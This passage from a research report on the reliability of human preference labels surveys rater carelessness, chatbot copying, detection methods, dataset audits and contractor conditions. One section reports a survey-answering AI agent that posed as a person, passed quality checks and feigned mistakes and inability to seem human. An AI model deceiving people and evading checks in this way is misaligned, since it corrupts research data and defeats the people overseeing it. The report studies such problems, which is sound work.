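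Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method on real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of preference labels from 227 raters, comparing each rater's times only among pairs of similar length. Response time was not a useful sign of preference strength. When they ranked pairs by how much raters agreed instead, the reward model gained three percentage points on a separate benchmark. They suggest that the times were misleading because raters also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices. Raters who labeled pairs quickly without reading them could also have made the times misleading. Few other datasets could settle the question, because standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, as Echenique and colleagues note.

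A company that records labelling times can use both interpretations in turn. It first sets aside labels given in less than a minimum reading time, then compares each remaining label with the same rater's labels on pairs of similar length. Without the first step, the pairs the programmer didn't read would rank highest among her labels. Even with it, a slow label may mean that the two responses were close in quality, that she lacked the knowledge to judge them, or that she took a phone call.

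### Which side the rater chose

If the software decides at random which answer appears on the left, a careful rater should choose the left about half of the time. A rater who clicks on the left without reading in a share s of the pairs, and reads the rest carefully, will choose the left in a share (1 + s)/2 of all pairs. Someone who chooses the left 60% of the time is therefore probably not reading a fifth of the pairs. Detecting this takes about 150 pairs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, and doesn't require an expert or a known answer.

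The company can run the repeat test with the sides swapped and look at the pairs where a rater picks the same side both times, which means she has contradicted herself. If these picks are evenly split between left and right, she is probably guessing or undecided. If nearly all of them are on the left, her choices follow the position.

A rater who favors the answer on one side may be struggling to judge rather than being lazy. For example, a layman who can't choose between two medical answers may pick the one he read first because he has to pick something. The company can check whether the habit depends on difficulty. A rater who shows it only on pairs she finds hard is probably using position to break ties, but one who also shows it when one of the answers is nonsense probably isn't reading.

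In 1,000 labels, a careful rater should have about one run of ten or more choices on the same side by chance alone, so a company that punished every such run would punish many good raters. A run of twenty would appear in only about one in a thousand records of that length. A rater can avoid suspicion by alternating sides, and one who always picks the longer answer passes every position test because her choices depend on length rather than position.

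### How many people ask a chatbot

A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) have the best evidence on how often this happens in online research, because they observed it directly. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, they obtained the chat histories and Prolific work records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, matched the two by time, and had a language model judge which chats had contributed to an answer.

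ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions, and the rate didn't detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. More than half of those submissions included help with fixed-choice or other exact answers, and a similar share included help with attitudes, preferences or evaluations. Preference labels fit both categories. Workers were unlikely to lose pay for using ChatGPT. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost exactly the rate for unassisted ones, and they paid for all 60 where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record.

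The true rate on Prolific could be higher, because three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, or lower, because the study included only regular ChatGPT users. Contract raters may behave differently from people who fill in surveys. Workers were more likely to use a chatbot on longer and better-paid tasks, though using one may itself make a task longer.

The rate of chatbot use depends heavily on the workforce. Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on two platforms in summer 2025. They suspected participants of using a chatbot if they copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every written answer, or admitted using AI. This applied to 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

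An automated agent can do the job with no person involved. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that answered surveys as an invented person. According to Mint's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish*, it passed 99.8% of common quality checks, partly by faking mistakes. When asked to quote a passage of the constitution word for word, which a machine can do at once and most people can't, the agent responded as if it couldn't.

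An agent's abilities don't show how many raters use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger, and Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that fully automated agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Some of the reassurance comes from people with an interest in the matter. One of Rothschild's co-authors works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study that found little infiltration so far had authors with similar ties, though an outside researcher called the study rigorous. Commercial agents may also be less deceptive than Westwood's. Xu and Malkin tried agents based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, which often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people.

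### Why copied labels look good

Suppose the programmer starts pasting her pairs into a chatbot that answers 95% of the golden questions correctly. She now passes nearly all of them, gives the same answer when a pair is repeated, even with the sides swapped, and takes several minutes over each pair because copying takes time. By every estimate described so far, she reads all her pairs and judges them well. Her labels are also as accurate on digoxin as on Python, so the company may pay her a bonus, send her harder medical pairs and use her labels to assess other raters.

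The layman might paste the digoxin pair into the same chatbot because he badly wants to get it right. His label and the traces of his work would look just like hers.

Speed is little help in catching raters who use chatbots. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 44% of whom had noticed chatbot use in their crowdsourced data. They relied mostly on writing style and unusually fast completion to detect it. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that suspected chatbot users were faster.

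Some people use a chatbot for only part of the work. In the same survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users correctly answered a multiple-choice question that tested whether they had understood a paragraph, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin found that every chatbot they tried answered it correctly, and they think the suspected users may have used chatbots for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. A rater who did the same with preference labels would give a polished reason for a careless choice, and a company that treated good reasons as a sign of effort would trust her too much.

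Xu and Malkin also tried disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, but at least 27% of participants may still have used a chatbot, and 29% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI seemed to work better. Suspected users fell from four in 50 to none in 50, though that difference could easily be chance.

### Detecting copied labels

Most detectors look for machine-written text, so they can't check a rater who only clicks on the better answer. Prolific's own detector, for example, covers only written answers. Even for written answers, *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing detectors fail against agents given a detailed persona. Its own method, which looks for answers that are more regular than people's usually are, works better but needs several written answers from each person and some answers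 known to be human. A visual puzzle can stop some bots, but it can't stop a person from using a chatbot in another tab, because that person can solve the puzzle. In one trial of the *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 people solved it, in about 11 seconds on average.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method for detecting chatbot use from the labels themselves. The company has its own chatbot label the same pairs and takes, for example, all those on which the chatbot prefers the left-hand answer. Careful raters will disagree with the chatbot on some of these pairs, and will tend to do so on the same ones. The method therefore scores raters on how much they agree with colleagues on these pairs beyond chance, as peer prediction does. A rater who copies the chatbot chooses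 the left-hand answer every time, so she scores about zero.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref by replacing some raters with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some chose at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. When one real rater and one cheater were picked at random, the real rater scored higher 85% of the time. With older methods, including Dawid and Skene's, the real rater scored higher between 65% and 70% of the time.

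Real cheaters may be harder to find. The method works best if the company uses the same chatbot as the cheaters. It can fail if a rater combines her own judgment with the chatbot's in a more complicated way than copying its choices on some pairs and judging the rest herself. It also becomes less useful as chatbots improve, because careful raters will have fewer sound reasons to disagree with them. A low score shows only that a rater adds little to what the chatbot provides, so an honest layman who is impressed by the answers the chatbot picks would also get a low score.

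None of these checks is dependable alone. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, similarly found that removing fake respondents usually improves the data but that no single method reliably solves the problem. Because a few people do most of the copying, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies. Leaving out the top 5% of users in their data would have cut the assisted share from 1% to 0.4%.

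Once a company suspects a rater, it can ask her to label some new pairs on a video call, with any chatbot closed. If a programmer stays accurate on Python pairs but falls to 50% on pairs about drug interactions, she could always judge the Python pairs herself but not the medical ones.

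## Audits of collected preference datasets

Once the raters have left, nobody can offer them a bonus, show them a pair again or watch them work. An auditor has only the data the company kept, often a single label per pair with no record of who gave it. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tried to compare groups of raters in four public datasets but could do so in only two. In the third, no two raters had judged the same answers. The published version of the fourth, HelpSteer2, contained combined scores without rater identities.

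When a dataset has only one label per pair, an auditor can compare that label only with an outside judgment, such as a reward model's score. Several labels per pair let the auditor compare raters with each other, and rater identities make it possible to check whether each rater's labels are consistent. These comparisons can all find suspicious labels, but it is much harder to establish afterwards whether the rater was unwilling, unable or neither.

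### Labels that reward models reject

Anthropic-HH is a widely used dataset from 2022 with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked it against eight reward models that had done well on a standard benchmark. For each pair of answers, they counted how many of the eight models scored the rater's chosen answer higher.

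About 26% of the labels had little or no support from the models, with 7% supported by none and 19% by one to three. The share with little or no support was 21% for labels about helpfulness and 39% for labels about harm.

All eight models preferred the same answer in 44% of the pairs, and the rater had chosen the other answer in about 16% of those. In one such pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One answer suggested a bed and toys, and the other suggested asking the dog. The rater preferred the answer that suggested asking the dog, and may have clicked without reading or may have found that answer funny.

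Yeh and colleagues looked for reasons by having three new raters judge each of 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of support, and explain their choices. The raters could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers identified six sources of unreliable labels from the results. The table shows how common each source was among three kinds of problem pair. The last column is an added judgment about whether the original rater had failed.

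| Source | Labels that no reward model supported | Pairs with two bad answers | Pairs that divided the new raters | Unwilling or unable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% | Could be either |
| The best answer depends on the user's tastes | 6% | 0% | 28% | Neither |
| Raters value different qualities | 6% | 25% | 29% | Neither |
| Raters set the bar at different heights | 6% | 0% | 37% | Neither |
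| Both answers are harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% | Neither, as the rater had to pick one |
| Both answers are false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% | Neither, unless the rater missed the problem |

The first column of figures covers only labels that most of the new raters also rejected. In one of the clear mistakes, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The original rater chose an answer that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Anyone who read both answers would probably notice the problem, so haste is the most likely explanation. But a sincere mistake about digoxin by a rater without medical training would be counted in the same row.

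The 64% figure comes from at most 40 pairs and applies only to the 7% of labels that no model supported. Clear mistakes in this group therefore make up no more than about 5% of the whole dataset, though there may be more among the labels with partial support. This makes the 26% figure a poor estimate of how many labels are bad. Many of those labels reflect differences in taste, or a forced choice between two answers that both explain how to cheat in an exam.

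The reward models and the new raters can also be wrong together. If they all preferred the confident answer about digoxin, the audit would record a pharmacist's correct label as a clear mistake. Yeh and colleagues used several models to reduce the effect of any one model's biases, but acknowledge that the committee may differ from true human preferences. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses a single reward model to run a similar check on newer datasets. Its results suggest that pairs about code are easier for both people and reward models to judge, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to see.

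Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to recheck any label that all the models reject. This only works while the raters are still available, but it could reveal more than a later audit. A rater who corrects her label as soon as she looks again was probably in a hurry. If she studies the pair and still can't see the problem, she may lack the knowledge to judge it. If she defends her choice with a good reason, the models may be wrong.

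### Disagreements over taste

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, and its creators helped the researchers publish the individual scores. Raters chose different winners in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

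The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer had 356 words while the other had 53. Formatting contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, unclear prompts to 20% and 22% respectively, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. Overall, taste or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

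The findings of Zhang and colleagues are good evidence that raters often disagree without anyone having failed. But the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the raters for their reasons. If one rater always clicks on the longer answer without reading, and another reads both and prefers the shorter one, an auditor would see two people with different tastes in length.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) restates the result as pure rater error causing fewer than 25% of disagreements. Many of the others could be mixed cases, in which one rater had an unusual taste and another was careless.

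The pairs with errors are the most likely to involve unable raters because errors can be hard to detect, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In one pair, a user asked for an efficient way to solve a number theory problem, and each answer recommended a different named algorithm. Few raters could have known whether either would work. But the audit can't find a mistake that every rater makes. If all the raters trust the confident answer about digoxin, they agree, and the pair never enters the sample.

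Training usually discards information about disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the majority labels from MultiPref. On average, it gave its preferred answer a probability of 79% when raters agreed and 80% when they were divided. The researchers also trained a model to predict the spread of the labels. Given a divided pair and another pair, this model identified the divided one about 62% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 46% for the standard model. That is better than chance but not accurate enough to replace a second rater.

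### Experts against crowdworkers

MultiPref can also help identify missing knowledge, because two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each pair. Jha took the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. These disagreements are good candidates for mistakes caused by lack of knowledge, since one careless click can't explain them.

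But the experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs. If expertise settled most comparisons, two experts should agree much more often. At least some of the gap between experts and crowdworkers may therefore be a difference in taste. An auditor would have to read the 9.2% to find out which ones depend on a fact.

Jha also found that the two groups did not disagree more when the answers came from models of similar quality. Weak judgment should cause more trouble on close comparisons than on easy ones, so this result seems to count against lack of skill as the explanation. The evidence is weak, however, because a strong model sometimes gives a bad answer, so a model's average quality is a poor guide to how close a particular pair of answers is.

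A company that looked only at averages would miss this. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by the experts' labels and by the crowdworkers' labels, and the order was the same. With ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that the two rankings would differ. Reward models are trained on individual pairs, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the labels are suitable for training one.

### People with no preference to report

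Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves. One of their datasets was PRISM, for which 1,500 people wrote their own prompts to chatbots and rated the answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the rater. Raters moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that they couldn't see the score from 1 to 100 behind it. Small differences between two ratings therefore mean little.

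Some people rated exactly the same answer from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted these cases into four types.

They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no opinion to report. One person greeted a chatbot with "Hello", got a friendly offer of help, and scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which a rater forms on the spot from whatever she notices. One person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other.

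Four cases were measurement artifacts, in which something went wrong with the rating process. In one, the chatbot had merely repeated the user's message, and the rater gave it 47 once and 1 another time. She probably hadn't read it when she gave it 47. In the last case, the rater had a genuine preference about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement, but had perhaps not fully settled it. Genuine preferences are usually stable, so a search for contradictions would find few of them.

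A person without an opinion is neither unwilling nor unable. She can read the chatbot's greeting carefully and understand it, and still have no reason to give it 50 rather than 100. Neither a bonus nor training would give her one. The political scientist Philip Converse described the same problem in opinion polls in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer that they are unsure or can't judge, and leaving routine greetings out of preference datasets. For constructed preferences, they suggest asking about separate qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, instead of one overall score.

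The boundaries between these types are uncertain, because the researchers classified contradictions based largely on what the rater was judging. They assigned all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges to non-attitudes, since they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. A rater who drags the slider without reading would leave the same scores. Another of the 25 non-attitudes involved an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, which one person scored 89 and then 15. She may not have known whether it was accurate, which would make her an unable rater.

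Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks. That doesn't rule out carelessness, because someone can pass a check and skip the next item. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't observe what raters were thinking, and that studying only contradictions can't show how common each type is.

They also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of her pairs of similar prompts. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. PRISM raters scored up to four answers to each opening prompt, and the count seems to include different answers to the same prompt, which may well deserve different scores.

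### No separate group of bad raters

The other dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues audited, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has more ratings from each person. In it, 100 people from Prolific each rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues chose many borderline prompts in order to study disagreement.

The raters saw each prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words. They found three such pairs, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

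Some raters may have seen a real difference between these requests, since the average rating also fell from 80 for the first to 65 for the second. A single researcher had judged the prompts equivalent.

For a broader measure, Ghafouri and colleagues used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. They then compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of the same number of prompts, drawn from her own ratings:

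$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of her ratings in random groups}}$$

Suppose a rater's scores for five prompts about privacy have a variance of 300, and random groups of five of her scores have an average variance of 600. Her inconsistency for that theme is 300/600, or 0.5. A value of 1 means that her ratings within the theme are no more alike than her ratings of random prompts. Dividing by each rater's own baseline keeps people who use the whole scale from looking inconsistent for that reason alone.

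Most raters had an average below 1, so their ratings had more structure than chance would produce. The averages varied smoothly, with no gap or second peak to distinguish a group of bad raters. Any cut-off would therefore separate people who behave almost identically.

In a statistical model of the inconsistency scores, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation, while lasting differences between raters accounted for about 11%. This supports using "unwilling" and "unable" to describe a rater working on a particular item rather than the rater in general.

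Ghafouri and colleagues also could not predict inconsistency from raters' age, education, politics or psychological traits. Li and colleagues found that some of these traits helped predict how harmful people thought the prompts were. For instance, people with more experience of online abuse rated the prompts as more harmful, and more educated people rated them as less harmful. The effects were small, but they suggest that differences in ratings between such groups reflect different views more than different levels of care.

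A smooth spread doesn't prove that there were no cheats. With only 100 raters and noisy scores, two overlapping groups can look like one.

The measure can also favor careless raters. Prompts on one theme can range from innocent to dangerous, so a careful rater's scores should vary. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt that mentions a child, without reading the rest, would look more consistent than one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's.

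### What filtering removes

The obvious use for such a score is to remove the raters who do worst on it. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were on average 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would make the dataset stricter, raising the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering changed this majority label for 18.6% of the 150 prompts, but that figure seems to combine two separate comparisons with the full group of raters. Removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the label for 17 prompts (about 11%), and removing the more consistent half changed it for 11 prompts.

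Nobody has an answer key showing whether the stricter labels are better. Strict raters may be more careful, or they may look more consistent because they give high scores to nearly everything on a worrying theme. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, but a company that filters this way changes its standard of harm, possibly without noticing.

To find out which raters filters remove, researchers need datasets that kept the labels of known bad raters. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two that they could use. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 items. The dataset's creators marked 19 of these raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers about their experience of that work, 40 of whom were marked as spammers.

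Fleisig and colleagues tested three ways of ranking raters and removed the lowest-ranked raters. MACE estimates how often each rater gives the true answer. CrowdTruth scores raters by their agreement with others but counts disagreement less on ambiguous items. Cohen's kappa, the simplest of the three, measures agreement and corrects for chance.

On DICES-350, MACE and kappa sorted raters into spammers and genuine raters more accurately than removing nobody would have, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. They did best at 2% to 4%, which is five people at most. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Removing a genuine rater lowers accuracy by as much as removing a spammer raises it, so at least half of the people removed from the survey at every cut-off were genuine.

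The filters also narrowed the range of opinion, and CrowdTruth narrowed it the most. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine raters.

The methods failed because real spammers were less random than the methods assume. Most gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. In a simulation, all three methods detected spammers who answered at random well. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, only MACE caught them, and only on DICES-350. On the survey, one answer was the most common for most questions, so a person who always gave it looked highly competent.

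These results come from two datasets, neither of which consists of preference labels. The datasets' creators identified the spammers using attention checks and other evidence, and may have misjudged some of them. Fleisig and colleagues still make a good case for removing very few people for disagreement alone, and for also using response times and questions with known answers.

A filter based on agreement between raters can rank an expert below a spammer. Suppose ten people label pairs of medical answers in which the confident answer is wrong 70% of the time. Seven are laymen who always choose the confident answer, two flip coins, and one is a pharmacist who is always right. On average, each layman agrees with the other nine raters 81% of the time, and each coin-flipper 50% of the time. The pharmacist's average is 34%, so the filter removes her first.

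Careful raters with minority views face the same risk, and their views can disappear from a dataset even if the company removes nobody. If 20% of raters hold a steady minority view and the company takes the majority vote of five random raters, that view becomes the label on only about 6% of pairs. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), most demographic groups consider some items unsafe that the majority labels safe. A model trained only on majority labels would not learn about those objections.

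Before removing a rater who often disagrees with the others, an auditor can check whether her disagreements are confined to one subject and whether people with a similar background share them. NUTMEG is based on this idea. The auditor can then ask an outside expert to judge some of the disputed pairs. If the expert agrees with a dissenting pharmacist about digoxin, for example, the company should relabel the other medical pairs. The company can run these checks only if it has kept each rater's identity and individual labels, including those of the raters it removed.

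## Reports from companies and their contract raters

A finished dataset rarely shows why a label is bad, but the rules raters worked under and their own accounts can help explain it. Journalists and unions have published some of both, and OpenAI described in a research paper how it chose its raters.

### Google's rule against skipping

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the rules for contract raters who judged answers from Google's Gemini models. The raters worked for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing company. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters were to skip a prompt under the old guidelines if they lacked "critical expertise" in a field such as coding or mathematics. Under the new guidelines, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the subject, instead of skipping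 the prompt.

Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a specialised question about cardiology, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped. After the change, raters could skip a task only if the prompt or the answer was missing, or if the task contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

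A rule like this makes willing raters rate pairs they are unable to judge. The layman who receives the digoxin pair is as conscientious as before, but he now has to rate it. One of Google's raters objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to somebody better qualified.

Google told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help to measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. It added that raters also assess style and format, which they can do without knowing the subject. The layman can see, for example, that the warning about clarithromycin is clumsily written. But if a team compares two versions of a model by their average ratings, mistaken ratings may indirectly affect the model by influencing which version the team releases.

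The notes could be useful if the company keeps them with the ratings. It could send the flagged answers to a pharmacist, ignore the layman's rating of accuracy but keep his rating of style, or count the notes by subject to see where it needs to hire. A note is also clearer than a skip because it gives a reason. For example, a programmer who often claims not to understand Python is probably avoiding work.

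These uses depend on the rating form. If the layman can give only one overall rating, it combines his opinion of the style with his guess about the medicine, and nobody can separate the two later. If the company drops the notes when it compiles the data, his rating looks just like a pharmacist's. Google didn't explain in its statement what it does with such notes.

### Time limits and training

Raters elsewhere describe other rules that lead to bad labels. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that organises Google workers, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents included content moderators and writers as well as raters, and their median pay was $15 an hour.

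About 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. At 240 words a minute, reading two 600-word answers would take all five minutes and leave no time to compare them.

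The effect of a time limit depends on what happens when it runs out. On some Outlier projects, the task expired at the limit and the worker lost all pay for it, so even a willing rater might be unable to finish. A worker at Telus, another data company, could spend ten minutes on a video but would be paid for only five, which gives even an able rater a reason to rush. Paying for the extra five minutes would help the Telus worker but wouldn't stop the Outlier task from expiring.

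AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* also reports that many workers in Europe and the US receive no pay for training and reduced pay for overtime. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working for a leading AI laboratory recalls that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over it.

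Many workers also said they lacked preparation. In the American survey, 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and another 37% said this happened at least once a month. Some had the relevant knowledge but couldn't use it. One worker with a PhD said a company had sought experts in biology, then given them nearly all the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

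Poor supervision can make a good rater look bad. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without such expertise had marked down their answer. Instead of dealing with appeals, managers often advised workers to raise their average score by doing more tasks. In the company's records, the expert would appear unable because the reviewer lacked knowledge.

Half of the respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% found them very unclear. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that the platform reveals little about suspensions in order to prevent scams. A cheat who learns which check caught her can avoid it next time, but a struggling rater can't improve without knowing what she got wrong. A company could reduce this conflict by explaining mistakes on golden questions it doesn't plan to reuse.

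The survey's percentages may not hold for data workers in general. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The survey is better evidence of how particular rules work than of how many companies have them.

### Spam in a programme for experts

Scale AI supplied contractors to help train Google's models through a programme called Bulba Experts. In June 2025, Inc. magazine published an account of the programme based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. According to Landymore's retelling in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents used "spam" to mean gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by a chatbot.

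These three kinds of spam have different causes. People who submit gibberish almost certainly aren't trying. Incorrect information might come from someone who is trying but doesn't know the subject. This was plausible here, because a former manager said that clients required certain degrees and nobody checked whether contributors had them. Chatbot text could come from either kind of contributor. Calling all three spam makes removing the contributor seem like the obvious remedy, even for people who only needed a different assignment.

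According to Inc., Scale's memos and guidelines called for staff to refuse or remove people from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A contributor's country doesn't show whether she is trying or what she knows. A ban would remove a careful physicist in Nairobi along with the spammers, and some spammers returned by using software that hides their location.

Checking degrees wouldn't have completely solved the problem either. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work and an advertisement that showed what looked like an Outlier dashboard. If someone buys a pharmacist's account, the company will trust the buyer with the digoxin pair.

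Business Insider reported that Scale also kept lists of suspected cheaters, and that it had banned nearly 1,000 contractors by mistake. Even a fairly accurate check can produce that many errors when most contractors are honest. For example, if 5% of 20,000 contractors cheat, a check that catches 90% of the cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest contractors would remove 900 cheaters and 950 honest contractors.

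Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents could be accurate even if the safeguards worked, since they describe what contributors submitted, not what Google received. The former manager thought there were too few people to track down the spammers, and recalled that another team had once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's own team. Without a count of the bad work in the delivered data, an outsider can't tell how well the safeguards worked.

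The spam in the documents was mostly written work, so it was easy to recognise as gibberish. A rater who put as little effort into preference labels would leave only a series of clicks, which would be harder to identify as spam.

### From checking with a chatbot to relying on it

Chatbots have since become a common way to avoid the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for 404 Media that several contractors who helped improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, International Business Times Australia's summary of the investigation, reports that some of the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. One worker said that colleagues used AI "all the time".

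The internal rules tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, which the rules call unreliable, and not to explain their suspicions to the person under review. Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

Some raters start using a chatbot because they're afraid of making mistakes, but immediately removing everyone who uses one treats them all as unwilling. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* retells interviews from New Scientist, including one with a worker called Carol. She was terrified of losing her income, so she began using a chatbot to check that her work followed the guidelines. She then found it easier to put everything through the chatbot. Clearer guidelines or feedback might have helped her at the start, when she doubted her ability, but would probably have done less once she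 was using the chatbot to save effort.

Carol's account suggests that fear can reduce effort as well as increase it. In the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues, workers who could lose their pay found more typos than those with guaranteed pay, but they had no chatbot to use. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) quotes a contractor who thought a "culture of fear" was bad for quality.

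### How OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT

OpenAI described its screening in unusual detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper about InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance website Upwork. The researchers considered four criteria together when choosing the raters who would produce training data. The last column of the table gives this report's judgment of what each criterion measured.

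| Test | Approximate standard | What a good result required |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging toxic, political or otherwise sensitive text | 75% agreement with the researchers | Care and a similar idea of what is sensitive |
| Ranking several answers to the same prompt | 75% agreement with the researchers | Care, good judgment and similar tastes |
| Writing answers to sensitive prompts | 6 out of 7, as scored by the researchers | Tact, writing skill and effort |
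| Naming the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech | No fixed standard | Confidence, which may or may not reflect skill |

No test measured care separately from skill. A candidate could fail the ranking test because she hurried, didn't understand the answers, or disagreed with the researchers about what makes an answer good. But candidates wanted the job, so a low score probably reflected weak skill or different standards more often than lack of effort. None of the tests was designed to check specialist knowledge, such as the ability to judge medical answers.

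The screening couldn't ensure that raters would stay careful once they had the job, so OpenAI relied more on how it ran the project. The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and rewrote confusing instructions. They also asked raters to skip any prompt with a very unclear task. All 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey said the instructions were clear, and about 90% said the pay was fair. About a third found the work repetitive. The half of the team that didn't answer may have been less satisfied, but the responses differ sharply from those in the union's survey.

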